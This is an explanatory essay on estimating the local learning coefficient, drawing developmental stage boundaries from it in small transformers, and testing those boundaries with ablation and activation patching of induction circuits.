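# Testing local learning coefficient stage boundaries with causal interventions

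## What do the local learning coefficient and causal interventions measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss landscape around one setting of its weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Researchers estimate the LLC repeatedly during training, plot the estimates, and treat the places where the curve levels off as boundaries between stages of development. Mechanistic interpretability, a separate line of research, uses causal interventions, in which researchers remove part of a network or replace what it computes and see which behavior breaks. Because the two methods work quite differently, whether they give the same timing for changes during training has to be tested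 empirically.

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The loss measures how bad its predictions are on a given set of data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss is higher when it gives less probability to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss, and researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, whose distinctive component is the attention head. At each position in a text, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that position and the earlier ones, then copies a mix of information from them, weighted by attention, into the current position. Heads in a second layer can use the output of heads in the first.

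### Volume near a minimum

Treat every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss as a height above each point. Pick a local minimum w*, draw a small ball around it, and ask how much of the ball has a loss within some tolerance ε of the loss at w*. Call that volume V(ε). It shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and the LLC is the exponent that governs how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the behavior of V(ε) as ε goes to zero:

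V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a positive whole number called the local multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many nearby weight settings do almost as well as w*. Such a minimum is degenerate, meaning the loss changes little or not at all along some directions in weight space.

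We can compute λ by hand for simple loss functions such as ℓ = w₁² + w₂². The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. Each quadratic direction contributes one half.

If the loss is flatter in one direction, as in ℓ = w₁² + w₂⁴, the first weight can still range over a distance of about √ε, but the second can range over about ε^(1/4), which is much larger when ε is small. The area is then proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. When the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the flattened region keeps a thousandth of its area, compared with a ten-thousandth for the disc.

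Finally, if we add a third weight that the earlier loss w₁² + w₂² ignores, the low-loss region becomes a thin cylinder running across the ball. Its length does not depend on ε, so the volume is still proportional to ε. The third weight therefore adds 0 to λ, which is still 1.

This makes the LLC something like a count of effective parameters, in units of one half. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it this way, but the contributions add up only when the directions do not interact. For example, the LLC of ℓ = w₁²w₂⁴ is 1/4, because setting either weight to zero keeps the loss at its minimum whatever the value of the other.

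Making the first bowl steeper doesn't change the exponent. If the function is 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse of area πε/10. This is a tenth of the original area at every tolerance, but halving the tolerance still halves it, so only the constant c has changed. For this reason Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as the broadness of a basin, which is how most people first picture it. Functions with the same curvature at a point can also have different LLCs there. The second derivatives of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are all zero at the origin, so no measure based on second derivatives there can distinguish the two functions, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

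### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a transformer with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues get at λ indirectly, through a quantity from Bayesian statistics called the free energy, which measures how much of the probability over weights sits in a neighborhood once the model has seen n data points. Near a local minimum the free energy grows like n·ℓ(w*) + λ·log n, so λ is the coefficient of the slowly growing term. After some approximations this leads to an estimator that is short enough to read at a glance:

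λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*) )

The term ℓ(w*) is the loss at the weights under study, and E[ℓ(w)] is the average loss over random nearby weights w, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). Here n is the number of data points, β is an inverse temperature, and their product nβ is the effective inverse temperature. A larger nβ concentrates the draws on weights with lower loss, and a larger localization strength γ keeps them closer to w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss above ℓ(w*) across these draws, multiplied by nβ.

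It may not be obvious why this should return an exponent. Consider a single direction with loss a·w², and ignore γ for the moment. The average loss of the draws comes out at 1/(2nβ), whatever the value of a, since a steeper bowl confines the draws to a narrower range and the two effects cancel exactly. Multiplying by nβ leaves one half. A quartic direction gives one quarter by the same calculation, and an unused one gives zero, just as the volumes did. (A γ large enough to compete with the data spoils the cancellation, which is one of several ways in which the sampler's settings shape the estimate.)

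Sampling exactly from this distribution is also infeasible, so the standard method approximates the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise and a term that pulls the weights back toward their starting point. One chain runs as follows.

1. Copy the checkpoint's weights w*. The chain starts there.
2. Take a small batch of data and compute the gradient of its loss at the chain's current weights w.
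3. Change the weights by (η/2)·( −nβ·∇ℓ(w) + γ·(w* − w) ), plus Gaussian noise of variance η, where η is the step size. The first term moves downhill, the second pulls back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps the chain from settling.
4. Record the batch's loss and go back to step 2, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
5. Average the recorded losses, usually over several independent chains and sometimes after discarding the early steps. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

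Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. Computing the whole curve took around 200 hours on a single GPU.

Learning coefficient estimates can be checked against exact values in one special case, deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Mathematicians have derived the exact values for these networks, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates followed them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, a standard image network, they had no true value to compare with, so they relied on comparisons between models that differ in only one respect. Transformers also lack known values, so the rises and falls of a transformer's curve may well be informative, but its absolute height can't be calibrated.

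A more awkward gap is that researchers apply the estimator at points the theory doesn't cover. The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss, which is the loss over the whole data distribution rather than a sample. A checkpoint halfway through training is usually not at a local minimum, because training is still reducing the loss. A sampling chain that starts on a slope can drift downhill. The average loss of its samples then falls below the starting loss, and the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent of this kind. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as γ is large enough, and they cite earlier work on small autoencoders that also found sensible values away from minima. They call a theoretical explanation an open problem, but suggest that the estimator may be returning the LLC of a different landscape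 in which the current weights are at a critical point.

The estimated-LLC curve measures how the loss at each checkpoint responds to random perturbations of the weights that are kept close to that checkpoint. There are good reasons to think this response tracks degeneracy, but no proof that it equals λ, the true LLC, at any given point in mid-training. Researchers smooth this curve and draw a stage boundary where its slope is close to zero. They can also restrict the sampler to the weights of a single head, or change the data, to get what they call a refined LLC.

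### Taking a mechanism apart

The induction circuit is the mechanism that comes up most often in this literature. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the surname "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". At "urs", a previous-token head in the earlier layer stores the information that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again much later in the text, an induction head in the later layer uses this stored information to attend to "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. Unlike memorizing common sequences, this rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

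The most direct test of whether a model depends on such a head is ablation, which means removing or replacing the head's output and measuring how much worse the model does. The difficulty is choosing what to put in place of that output.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. It is simple, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the standing objection that zero is an arbitrary point. Nothing in training makes a vector of zeros stand for "no information", and the later layers may never have received one, so part of the damage can come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another, randomly chosen input. Both keep whatever the head contributes on every input and remove only what varies. The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. If a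 head adds the same vector regardless of the text, zero ablation might severely damage the model's performance, while mean ablation would change nothing.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, from resample ablation, which inserts activations that really occur and averages the effects. The average activation may not resemble any real one. All three ablation variants appear in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), where the ablation score is the difference in loss before and after the replacement.

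The cleanest test input for the induction head is a string of random tokens repeated once. The first copy is unpredictable, but a working induction circuit can predict nearly all of the second, so ablating the induction head should raise the loss on the second copy and barely change it on the first. The same logic applies to large models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small share of the heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to the level of random guessing.

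Activation patching is the more targeted tool. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation, and then runs the model on a second prompt while replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the result concerns only the difference between the two prompts.

In the induction circuit, the result of patching depends on which token the altered prompt changes. Suppose the clean prompt is "A B … A", where the circuit predicts B, and the altered prompt is "A C … A", where it predicts C. The induction head's output at the last position of the altered prompt is saved and patched into the clean run. If the prediction shifts from B toward C, that head carries the information about which token followed A. Patching the previous-token head with the same pair should have no effect,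 because its output encodes "preceded by A" in both prompts. Testing that head requires changing the first A instead, to give "X B … A". Its output then encodes "preceded by X", so the induction head finds no match for the final A, and patching this output into the clean run should break the prediction of B. A researcher who tried only the first pair would wrongly conclude that the previous-token head does not matter.

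The direction of patching also matters. Patching from an altered prompt into a clean run (noising) tests whether an activation is necessary for the behavior. Patching from the clean prompt into an altered run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes ablation as a test of necessity and patching in clean activations as a test of sufficiency. Neither result implies the other. Some networks contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then compensate for part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% compensation from *The Hydra Effect*. So a large effect from ablating a head is fairly strong evidence that the model was using it, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it was not.

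### Attention scores and what they leave open

Interventions are laborious, and much of the evidence about when mechanisms form comes from watching the network without touching it. The usual measure for induction heads is an attention score. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the prompt is a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens repeated once, and the induction score of a head is

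I = (1/(N−1)) · Σ a(i, i−N+1), for i from N+1 to 2N−1

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In words, it is the average attention that tokens in the second copy pay to whatever followed their own first appearance. A score near 1 means that the head looks almost exclusively where an induction head should look. Olsson and colleagues call this property prefix matching, and they require a second one before they count something as an induction head: its output must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

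Attention shows where a head reads from, but not whether the rest of the network uses what the head writes. A head can therefore attend to the right tokens without affecting the model's output. It makes sense to use the induction score to pick candidate heads and an intervention to test them. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* does this by ablating heads in descending order of induction score and, for comparison, ablating random heads from outside the top 300.

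An attention score can miss part of how a model lowers its loss, as an experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows. The researchers trained a small transformer to pick the right label from examples in its context, and scored each head by its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. Scores in the second layer rose as the loss suddenly dropped. The researchers then cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output while holding the second-layer activations at their normal values. At the end of training, this reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, the same cut showed that the first-layer heads were helping to keep the loss down by some other means, which the second-layer attention scores did not reveal.

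Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning (the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text) as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where they could ablate heads and reverse-engineer the circuit. For large models they rate it as medium, and the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is correlational.

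Like the observational measures, the estimated LLC does not test whether a given head supports a given behavior. Sampling perturbs all the weights together in small steps and measures only how the loss on the chosen data responds. The LLC and the effect of removing a head need not change together. A head whose attention pattern has become very sharp could tolerate small changes to the weights that produce the pattern, which would make it more degenerate, yet the behavior could still fail if the head were removed. A head may also be decisive on repeated random tokens but make little difference to the average loss on ordinary text, which the sampler usually uses.

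Hoogland and colleagues found that most of the stages they identified from local learning coefficient (LLC) curves in two small transformers coincided with recognizable changes in structure and behavior, but they left establishing a causal connection to future work. The timing would match if the forming circuit itself reshaped the loss landscape, but also if other weights reorganized over the same few thousand steps, or if something else caused both the circuit to form and the landscape to change. The central question is whether anyone has the evidence to tell these cases apart.

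## How are stage boundaries drawn, and what evidence came with them?

Hoogland and colleagues developed the method of dividing a transformer's training at plateaus in the estimated LLC, and tried it on two small models. One is the two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. It lacks the multilayer perceptrons (blocks that process each position separately) that most transformers place between attention layers. They chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had already studied the circuits that form in similar models, and trained it to predict the next token on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

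The other transformer has about 50,000 weights and learns in-context linear regression. For each sequence, the researchers draw a random vector t, which defines the task, and a series of random inputs x. The model sees each input followed by its answer, which is t·x plus noise, and has to predict each answer from its input and the earlier pairs. Each sequence has a new t, so the model can do well only by inferring t from those pairs.

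### Why a plateau and not a jump

Hoogland and colleagues put stage boundaries where the LLC levels off, although one might expect them where it jumps if the LLC describes the solution a network has found. They justify this by analogy with Bayesian learning, in which a learner holds a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability near a local minimum is proportional to e^(−F), where F ≈ nℓ + λ log n is the free energy from the derivation of the estimator, so almost all the probability is near the minimum with the lowest free energy.

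Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, and another a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 30. After 1,000 data points their free energies are about 569 and 607, so nearly all the probability is near the simpler solution. After 2,000 data points they are about 1,076 and 1,028, and the order has reversed. The two are equal at about n = 1,460, and because the probability depends exponentially on free energy, almost all of it shifts within a hundred or so data points of that point. The LLC jumps from 10 to 30 as the learner moves to the more accurate and more complex solution.

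Earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input) found rapid transitions of this kind during ordinary training too, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual. The pauses before and after a rise are easier to date than the rise itself, which can take thousands of steps. In the Bayesian picture, the probability is stably concentrated around one minimum during these pauses.

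Each stage is a period of change, and a boundary marks the pause between one change and the next. If the analogy holds, a circuit should form somewhere between a boundary at step 8,500 and the following boundary, rather than at step 8,500 itself.

The analogy is loose, though. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights instead of redistributing probability, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the two processes is not yet understood. The worked example also covers only transitions to a higher LLC, whereas the estimated LLC falls in three of their ten stages. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, so those stages might reflect a drift toward simpler solutions. But they point out that an idealized Bayesian learner should not have concentrated on the more complex of two equally accurate solutions in the first place. The formula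 gives a reason to try plateaus as boundaries but doesn't prove that boundaries belong there.

### The boundary rule

The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, and fit a Gaussian process (a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points) to the estimates.
2. Compute the slope of the fitted curve with respect to log t, where t is now the training step.
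3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens at a peak or a trough.
4. Where the curve flattens without turning, mark a boundary if the absolute value of the slope falls below a chosen tolerance and is at a local minimum there.

The local-minimum condition in step 4 stops one flat stretch from producing several adjacent boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues measure the slope against log t because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. This slope is the slope against t multiplied by t, so peaks and troughs, where the slope is zero, are unaffected. Flat shoulders are affected. A rise of 0.001 per step becomes a slope of 0.9 at step 900 but 17 at step 17,000, so a late shoulder has to be much flatter per step to pass the same tolerance.

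In the language model, the estimated LLC rises over the first two stages, falls over the third, and rises again over the last two. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are therefore a peak and a trough. Those at 900 and 17,000 have a net rise on both sides, so they are presumably shoulders and depend on the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues also list checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing among the choices that affect the result, although the first four stages appeared in all five of their runs with different random seeds.

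### Stages of the language model

To check whether the stages were meaningful, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model at the same times. They used behavioral measures, which depend only on the model's predictions, and observational measures, which involve inspecting weights or attention patterns without altering them. The table lists both separately from interventions.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in estimated LLC | Behavioral evidence | Observational evidence | Interventional evidence |
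|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | +26.4 | Predictions approach two-token statistics | – | – |
| LM2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | Better predictions on common three- and four-token sequences | Positional vectors fall into line; future induction heads start reading from first-layer heads | Zeroing the positional embedding starts to hurt |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −1.57 | – | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token | – |
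| LM4 | 17,000 | +8.62 | In-context learning improves | The same two heads continue to change; two second-layer heads develop prefix matching | – |
| LM5 | 50,000 | +1.77 | – | – | – |

The first two stages account for 48.9 of the net rise of 57.7. The two stages in which the induction circuit takes its final form add a net of only about 7, with a fall in one and a rise in the other.

During LM1 the model learns bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. Hoogland and colleagues counted these frequencies in the training data and measured how far the model's predictions were from them at each checkpoint. The distance was smallest around the end of LM1, when the model's score was only 0.3 nats (a unit of information) worse than the best achievable. This is probably the cleanest match in the study, because the behavioral measure has its own turning point close to the boundary.

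A one-layer language model complicates the match. It also reached its best bigram score at step 900, when it began to benefit noticeably from positional information and to predict common sequences better. But step 900 is the one-layer model's second boundary, and it follows a fall in the estimated LLC between steps 400 and 900 that Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate. The two models' behavior changed in much the same way at the same step, although their LLC curves had different shapes up to that point.

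### The positional-embedding ablation

For LM2, Hoogland and colleagues intervened on the positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text. They set these vectors to zero during evaluation and measured the test loss at points throughout training. The ablated model's loss diverged from the intact model's during LM2.

The timing fits the account of LM1. A model that relies on bigram statistics needs only the current token, so removing its positional information should barely hurt its predictions. Predicting the end of a three- or four-token sequence also requires knowing which tokens came just before, and in what order. The ablation thus supports the bigram measurements with a different kind of evidence. It also shows that the model has come to depend on position, which a change in the embedding's appearance alone would not show.

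Zeroing every positional vector is still a coarse test. It affects all the heads at once, so it can't identify which heads use positional information or what they use it for. Zero ablation can also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, so some of the rise in loss may come from that mismatch rather than the missing information. The two loss curves also separate gradually, so comparing their separation with a boundary at step 900 requires deciding how large a gap counts as an onset.

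Hoogland and colleagues also examined the embedding's positional vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. By step 6,400, just before the end of LM2, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among these vectors, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The vectors lay close to a line, possibly a curved one, in a 256-dimensional space. This arrangement would plausibly make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens, but they did not test this.

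Hoogland and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent sequences of each length and compared the model's loss on the last token with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The scores for three- and four-token sequences improved greatly during LM2. This is behavioral evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show whether the model was using previous-token heads to memorize the sequences, a possibility the researchers mention.

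### The induction circuit in LM3 and LM4

Two first-layer heads and two second-layer heads make up the final induction circuit. To measure how the two layers connect, Hoogland and colleagues used a composition score, computed from the weights alone:

‖M·W_OV‖ / (‖M‖·‖W_OV‖)

Here W_OV is the matrix that determines what the first-layer head writes, M is the matrix through which the second-layer head reads when computing where to attend, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. A high score means the second-layer head reads from directions the first-layer head writes to.

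The scores of the future induction heads began to rise near the start of LM2, more than 5,000 steps before LM3, the stage in which the previous-token heads are supposed to form. Some first-layer heads also began attending more to the previous token during LM2. The circuit was therefore already forming before the boundary at step 6,500. It was still forming after the boundary at step 8,500, since the previous-token scores of the two first-layer heads rose in both LM3 and LM4.

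The researchers measured attention on random tokens so that no memorized sequence could help. For the previous-token score, they generated 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and measured the attention from the final token to the one before it. For prefix matching, they used 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens in which one token, A, appeared twice. In the appendix, they define this score as the attention from the second A to the first A. An induction head attends to the token after the first A, so this may be an error in the description. Prefix matching rose during LM4 in the two second-layer heads, and the model's in-context learning improved in the same stage.

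All of this fits the formation of an induction circuit, and the agreement between weights, attention and behavior makes that interpretation more convincing than any one measure would. But Hoogland and colleagues did not compare an ablation of the heads with the stage boundaries for LM3 and LM4, as they did with the positional embedding in LM2. The circuit's formation during one of the stages is also weak evidence for the boundaries, because the stages cover all of training and every change must fall inside one. A change that starts and finishes near a stage's boundaries would be stronger evidence. Prefix matching comes closest, because its rise is confined to LM4.

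LM3 is also unusual because the estimated LLC falls while new structure is appearing. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may have to do with interaction between heads, and recommend studying it with mechanistic interpretability. They found no significant change in LM5, but note that their measures may have missed one and that other changes may be too small to appear in the LLC curve.

### Stages of the regression model

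The evidence for the regression model's stages is behavioral and observational.

| Stage | Ends at step | Behavioral evidence | Observational evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | Predictions shrink toward zero for every input | – |
| LR2 | 40,000 | In-context learning appears | Embeddings begin to collapse; several heads settle into fixed attention patterns |
| LR3 | 126,000 | Errors grow on unusually large inputs | Many weights in the final normalization layer go to zero |
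| LR4 | 320,000 | Errors on such inputs continue to grow | The collapse spreads to earlier normalization layers |
| LR5 | End of training | – | – |

In LR1 the model learns to predict zero, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples because the task vectors average to zero. The mean squared prediction reached its minimum of 0.1 slightly after LR1 ended, below the 0.125 variance of the noise in the answers. LR1 resembles the language model's bigram phase because both networks first learn the best prediction available from the current input alone.

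The longer stages are harder to match to single events. In-context learning emerged during the first half of LR2, and at first the model got worse at predicting answers late in the sequence as it got better at predicting early ones. Around step 23,000, its use of later examples stopped improving, while its use of early ones kept improving for the rest of training. No stage boundary falls near that step. On extremely large inputs, the model's predictions drifted further toward zero between about steps 23,000 and 80,000, crossing the boundary at 40,000. Hoogland and colleagues say such measurements may reveal additional substages in LR2 and LR3.

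The estimated LLC rises during LR2 and then falls through LR3 and LR4. The fall has at least a partial explanation in the normalization layers, which rescale each dimension of the network's internal vectors by a learned weight. When one of these weights reaches exactly zero, that dimension no longer varies with the input, and some of the next layer's weights stop affecting the output, so changing them leaves the loss unchanged. In the final normalization layer, a large fraction of the weights did go to zero during LR3 and LR4, so the model came to make its predictions from a handful of dimensions.

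This argument goes beyond a coincidence in timing by giving a reason why the structural change should lower the LLC, but Hoogland and colleagues present it as a conjecture about part of the decrease. It requires the weights to be exactly zero, and the weights in the intermediate normalization layers became small but did not come as close to zero as those in the final one. The intermediate layers also began changing halfway through LR2, when the estimated LLC was still rising.

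### Would ordinary curvature have found the same boundaries?

The first two stage boundaries are clearly visible in the regression model's loss curve, but the language model's boundaries are not clearly visible in its own. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a more demanding comparison than the loss curve. Researchers commonly use it to measure how sharply the loss landscape curves. Hoogland and colleagues computed its trace and largest eigenvalues, which are dominated by the most steeply curved directions, for the regression model.

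Curvature and the estimated LLC both rose early in LR2, but at around step 20,000 the curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, until the curvature began to rise at around step 120,000. Hoogland and colleagues count only one of the four LLC boundaries as visible in the Hessian statistics (presumably the one at step 126,000).

This is good evidence that the LLC curve contains information that curvature does not. It is weaker evidence that the LLC boundaries are better, because the comparison treats them as the standard and counts how many do not show up in the Hessian. The turn in the curvature at around 20,000 matches no LLC boundary, but it is close to the point at 23,000 where the model stopped getting better at using later examples, though that may be a coincidence. A fair comparison of the two measures would need a set of changes dated independently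 of both.

### Coincidence and causation

The strength of the claims varies across versions of this work. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied an early version in 2024, describes in-context learning as emerging in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop version about the language model by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, describes decomposing training into discrete stages and connecting them to changes in structure and behavior. The title of another version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, makes a causal claim. Hoogland and colleagues replaced "Drives" with "and" in the title of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

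The text changed in the same direction as the title. In the "Drives" version, plateaus divide training into developmental stages. The later version describes "approximate developmental stages" whose resolution depends on how densely the researchers saved checkpoints and how precise the estimates are. In the discussion, Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages "roughly coincided" with significant changes in the models. The newer title fits the evidence better, but the reason for the change isn't clear from the titles alone.

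Ablation at a checkpoint cannot test whether degeneracy "drives" development. Zeroing the positional embedding shows that the model depends on it at that point in training. Showing that degeneracy drives development would require evidence that the shape of the loss landscape influences which structures training produces. The influence could equally run the other way, as in the argument about normalization weights, where the structural change comes first and creates the degeneracy.

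Hoogland and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the causal question open, besides the requirement that weights reach exactly zero. They don't know whether the collapses they identified account for the whole fall in the estimated LLC. Theorists would also need to relate Bayesian learning to gradient descent well enough for the free energy argument to apply to real training. Finally, Hoogland and colleagues describe the two transformers as case studies, and expect that different architectures, data or training settings may produce different stages.

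## What would show that a boundary marks a real mechanism?

Suppose a stage boundary falls at step 8,500, and at about the same step an induction head starts to matter to the model's predictions. Someone who reports the match could be making any of three claims:

- The boundary and the mechanism share a date.
- The formation of the mechanism produces the change in the LLC.
- The change in degeneracy drives the formation of the mechanism.

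To support the claim that a boundary and a mechanism share a date, researchers have to date both in the same training run and show that the dates are closer than chance would predict. Ablation at saved checkpoints can date the mechanism. It can't support either causal claim, however many checkpoints it covers, because it doesn't show what the loss landscape would have looked like if the head had never formed, or whether the head would have formed in a different landscape. An appendix to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* explains that a series of ablations gives only correlational evidence about learning, even though each one is a causal experiment on a frozen model.

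Testing the causal claims requires changing either the mechanism or the degeneracy during training and measuring the effect on the other. If the mechanism produces the LLC change, blocking the mechanism should remove the change. If degeneracy drives the mechanism, altering the degeneracy should change when the mechanism forms. Both experiments take much more compute than ablating saved checkpoints, so it makes sense to check first whether the mechanism forms at the LLC boundary.

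### Testing for a shared date

A careful test would go roughly as follows.

1. Fix the boundaries. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint, choose the smoothing and the tolerance, and write down the resulting boundaries before looking at any ablation. Otherwise it's too easy to settle on the smoothing that puts a boundary next to a known circuit.
2. Fix the candidate component, the behavior, the ablation method and the metric. For an induction head, the behavior might be predicting the second copy of a repeated string of random tokens.
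3. Ablate or patch the candidate at every checkpoint on the LLC curve.
4. Date its onset and saturation by stated thresholds. Onset might be the first checkpoint at which ablation does 10% of the damage it does at the end of training, and saturation the first at which it does 90%.
5. Repeat the analysis on control components, such as heads in the same layer that play no part in the circuit. If their onsets fall near boundaries just as often, the match has nothing to do with the circuit.
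6. Search the boundary-free periods just as hard, and count any onset there as a miss.
7. Repeat everything with several random seeds, estimating a new LLC curve for each run.

Barez and colleagues point out that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. A researcher who picks a candidate head from the finished model and traces it back through training might therefore date when that head took over from another. It would be safer to screen the heads again at each checkpoint and ablate all the qualifying heads together.

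A boundary is a pause between changes, so a test should compare the mechanism's whole period of formation with the stage. Hoogland and colleagues place one stage of their language model's training between steps 8,500 and 17,000. A mechanism that begins to form at step 8,700 and saturates at 16,000 fits this stage well. A mechanism that begins to form at 8,700 but doesn't saturate until 40,000 matches the boundary at 8,500 equally well. But if its formation were what moved the LLC, it would be odd for the curve to level off at 17,000, with most of the formation still to come.

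Thresholds aren't the only way to define an onset. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the step t at which a curve f bends upward most sharply, by maximizing

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

This formula compares the rise over the next Δ steps with the rise over the previous Δ. It removes the threshold but introduces a window, which limits its precision. With the example value of Δ = 5,000, it would be far too coarse for Hoogland and colleagues' third stage, which lasts 2,000 steps.

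### How often would a match happen by chance?

Hoogland and colleagues' language model has four internal boundaries, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Here, an onset matches a boundary if it lies within a factor of 1.25 of it, so any onset from step 720 to step 1,125 matches the boundary at 900. Suppose the onset is unrelated to the boundaries and equally likely to fall anywhere between steps 100 and 50,000 on a log scale.

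The scale has length ln(50,000/100) ≈ 6.21. Each boundary has a matching window of length 2·ln(1.25) ≈ 0.446, so the four windows total 1.785. The windows around 6,500 and 8,500 overlap between 6,800 and 8,125, so we subtract ln(8,125/6,800) ≈ 0.178 to avoid counting that stretch twice. The windows then cover 1.607 of the 6.21, so a random onset matches some boundary about 26% of the time.

Researchers usually try more than one metric. With five independent metrics, the probability that at least one matches by chance is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. Measurements of the same circuit tend to rise together, so the actual probability is likely between 26% and 78%. One match among several attempts is therefore very weak evidence.

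The 26% also depends on the assumptions. Starting the scale at step 10 lowers it to 19%. If onsets can only fall between steps 900 and 17,000, where much of this model's development takes place, it rises to about 40%. A stricter tolerance factor of 1.1 gives 12%, but this only helps if the checkpoints are close enough together to date an onset that precisely.

Comparing whole intervals helps much more. If we draw two random dates from the same scale and call the earlier one the onset and the later one the saturation, they have about a 1% chance of matching both ends of the stage from 8,500 to 17,000, each within a factor of 1.25. The chance that they match any one of the three stages with an internal boundary at both ends is about 3%. Even with five independent metrics, the chance of at least one false match is about 14%.

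Repeating the test over seeds is informative when the dates of the boundary and the head vary between runs, because a researcher can then check whether the runs in which the head forms late also have a late boundary. If the boundary always falls near 8,500 and the head always appears near 9,000 for unrelated reasons, every new seed will reproduce the coincidence.

### How ablation and patching can give the wrong date

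All of this assumes that the intervention dates the mechanism correctly, and there are several ways for it to fail.

An intervention can give misleading results if it produces activations the model doesn't normally encounter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One method adds random noise to the internal vector for the second "John". The other replaces that "John" with "Mary", so the sentence is still ordinary but the correct answer becomes "John". The two methods identified different sets of attention heads as important. With noise, one first-layer head even appeared to harm performance on the task, although earlier work had found that it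 helped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping tokens instead.

This matters more in a series of checkpoints than in a single model. If the network becomes more brittle as it trains, the damage from a crude ablation will grow even if the network's real reliance on the component doesn't. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a component could become vestigial yet remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does harm. Running two replacement methods, such as mean and resample ablation, at every checkpoint would at least show which dates depend on the method.

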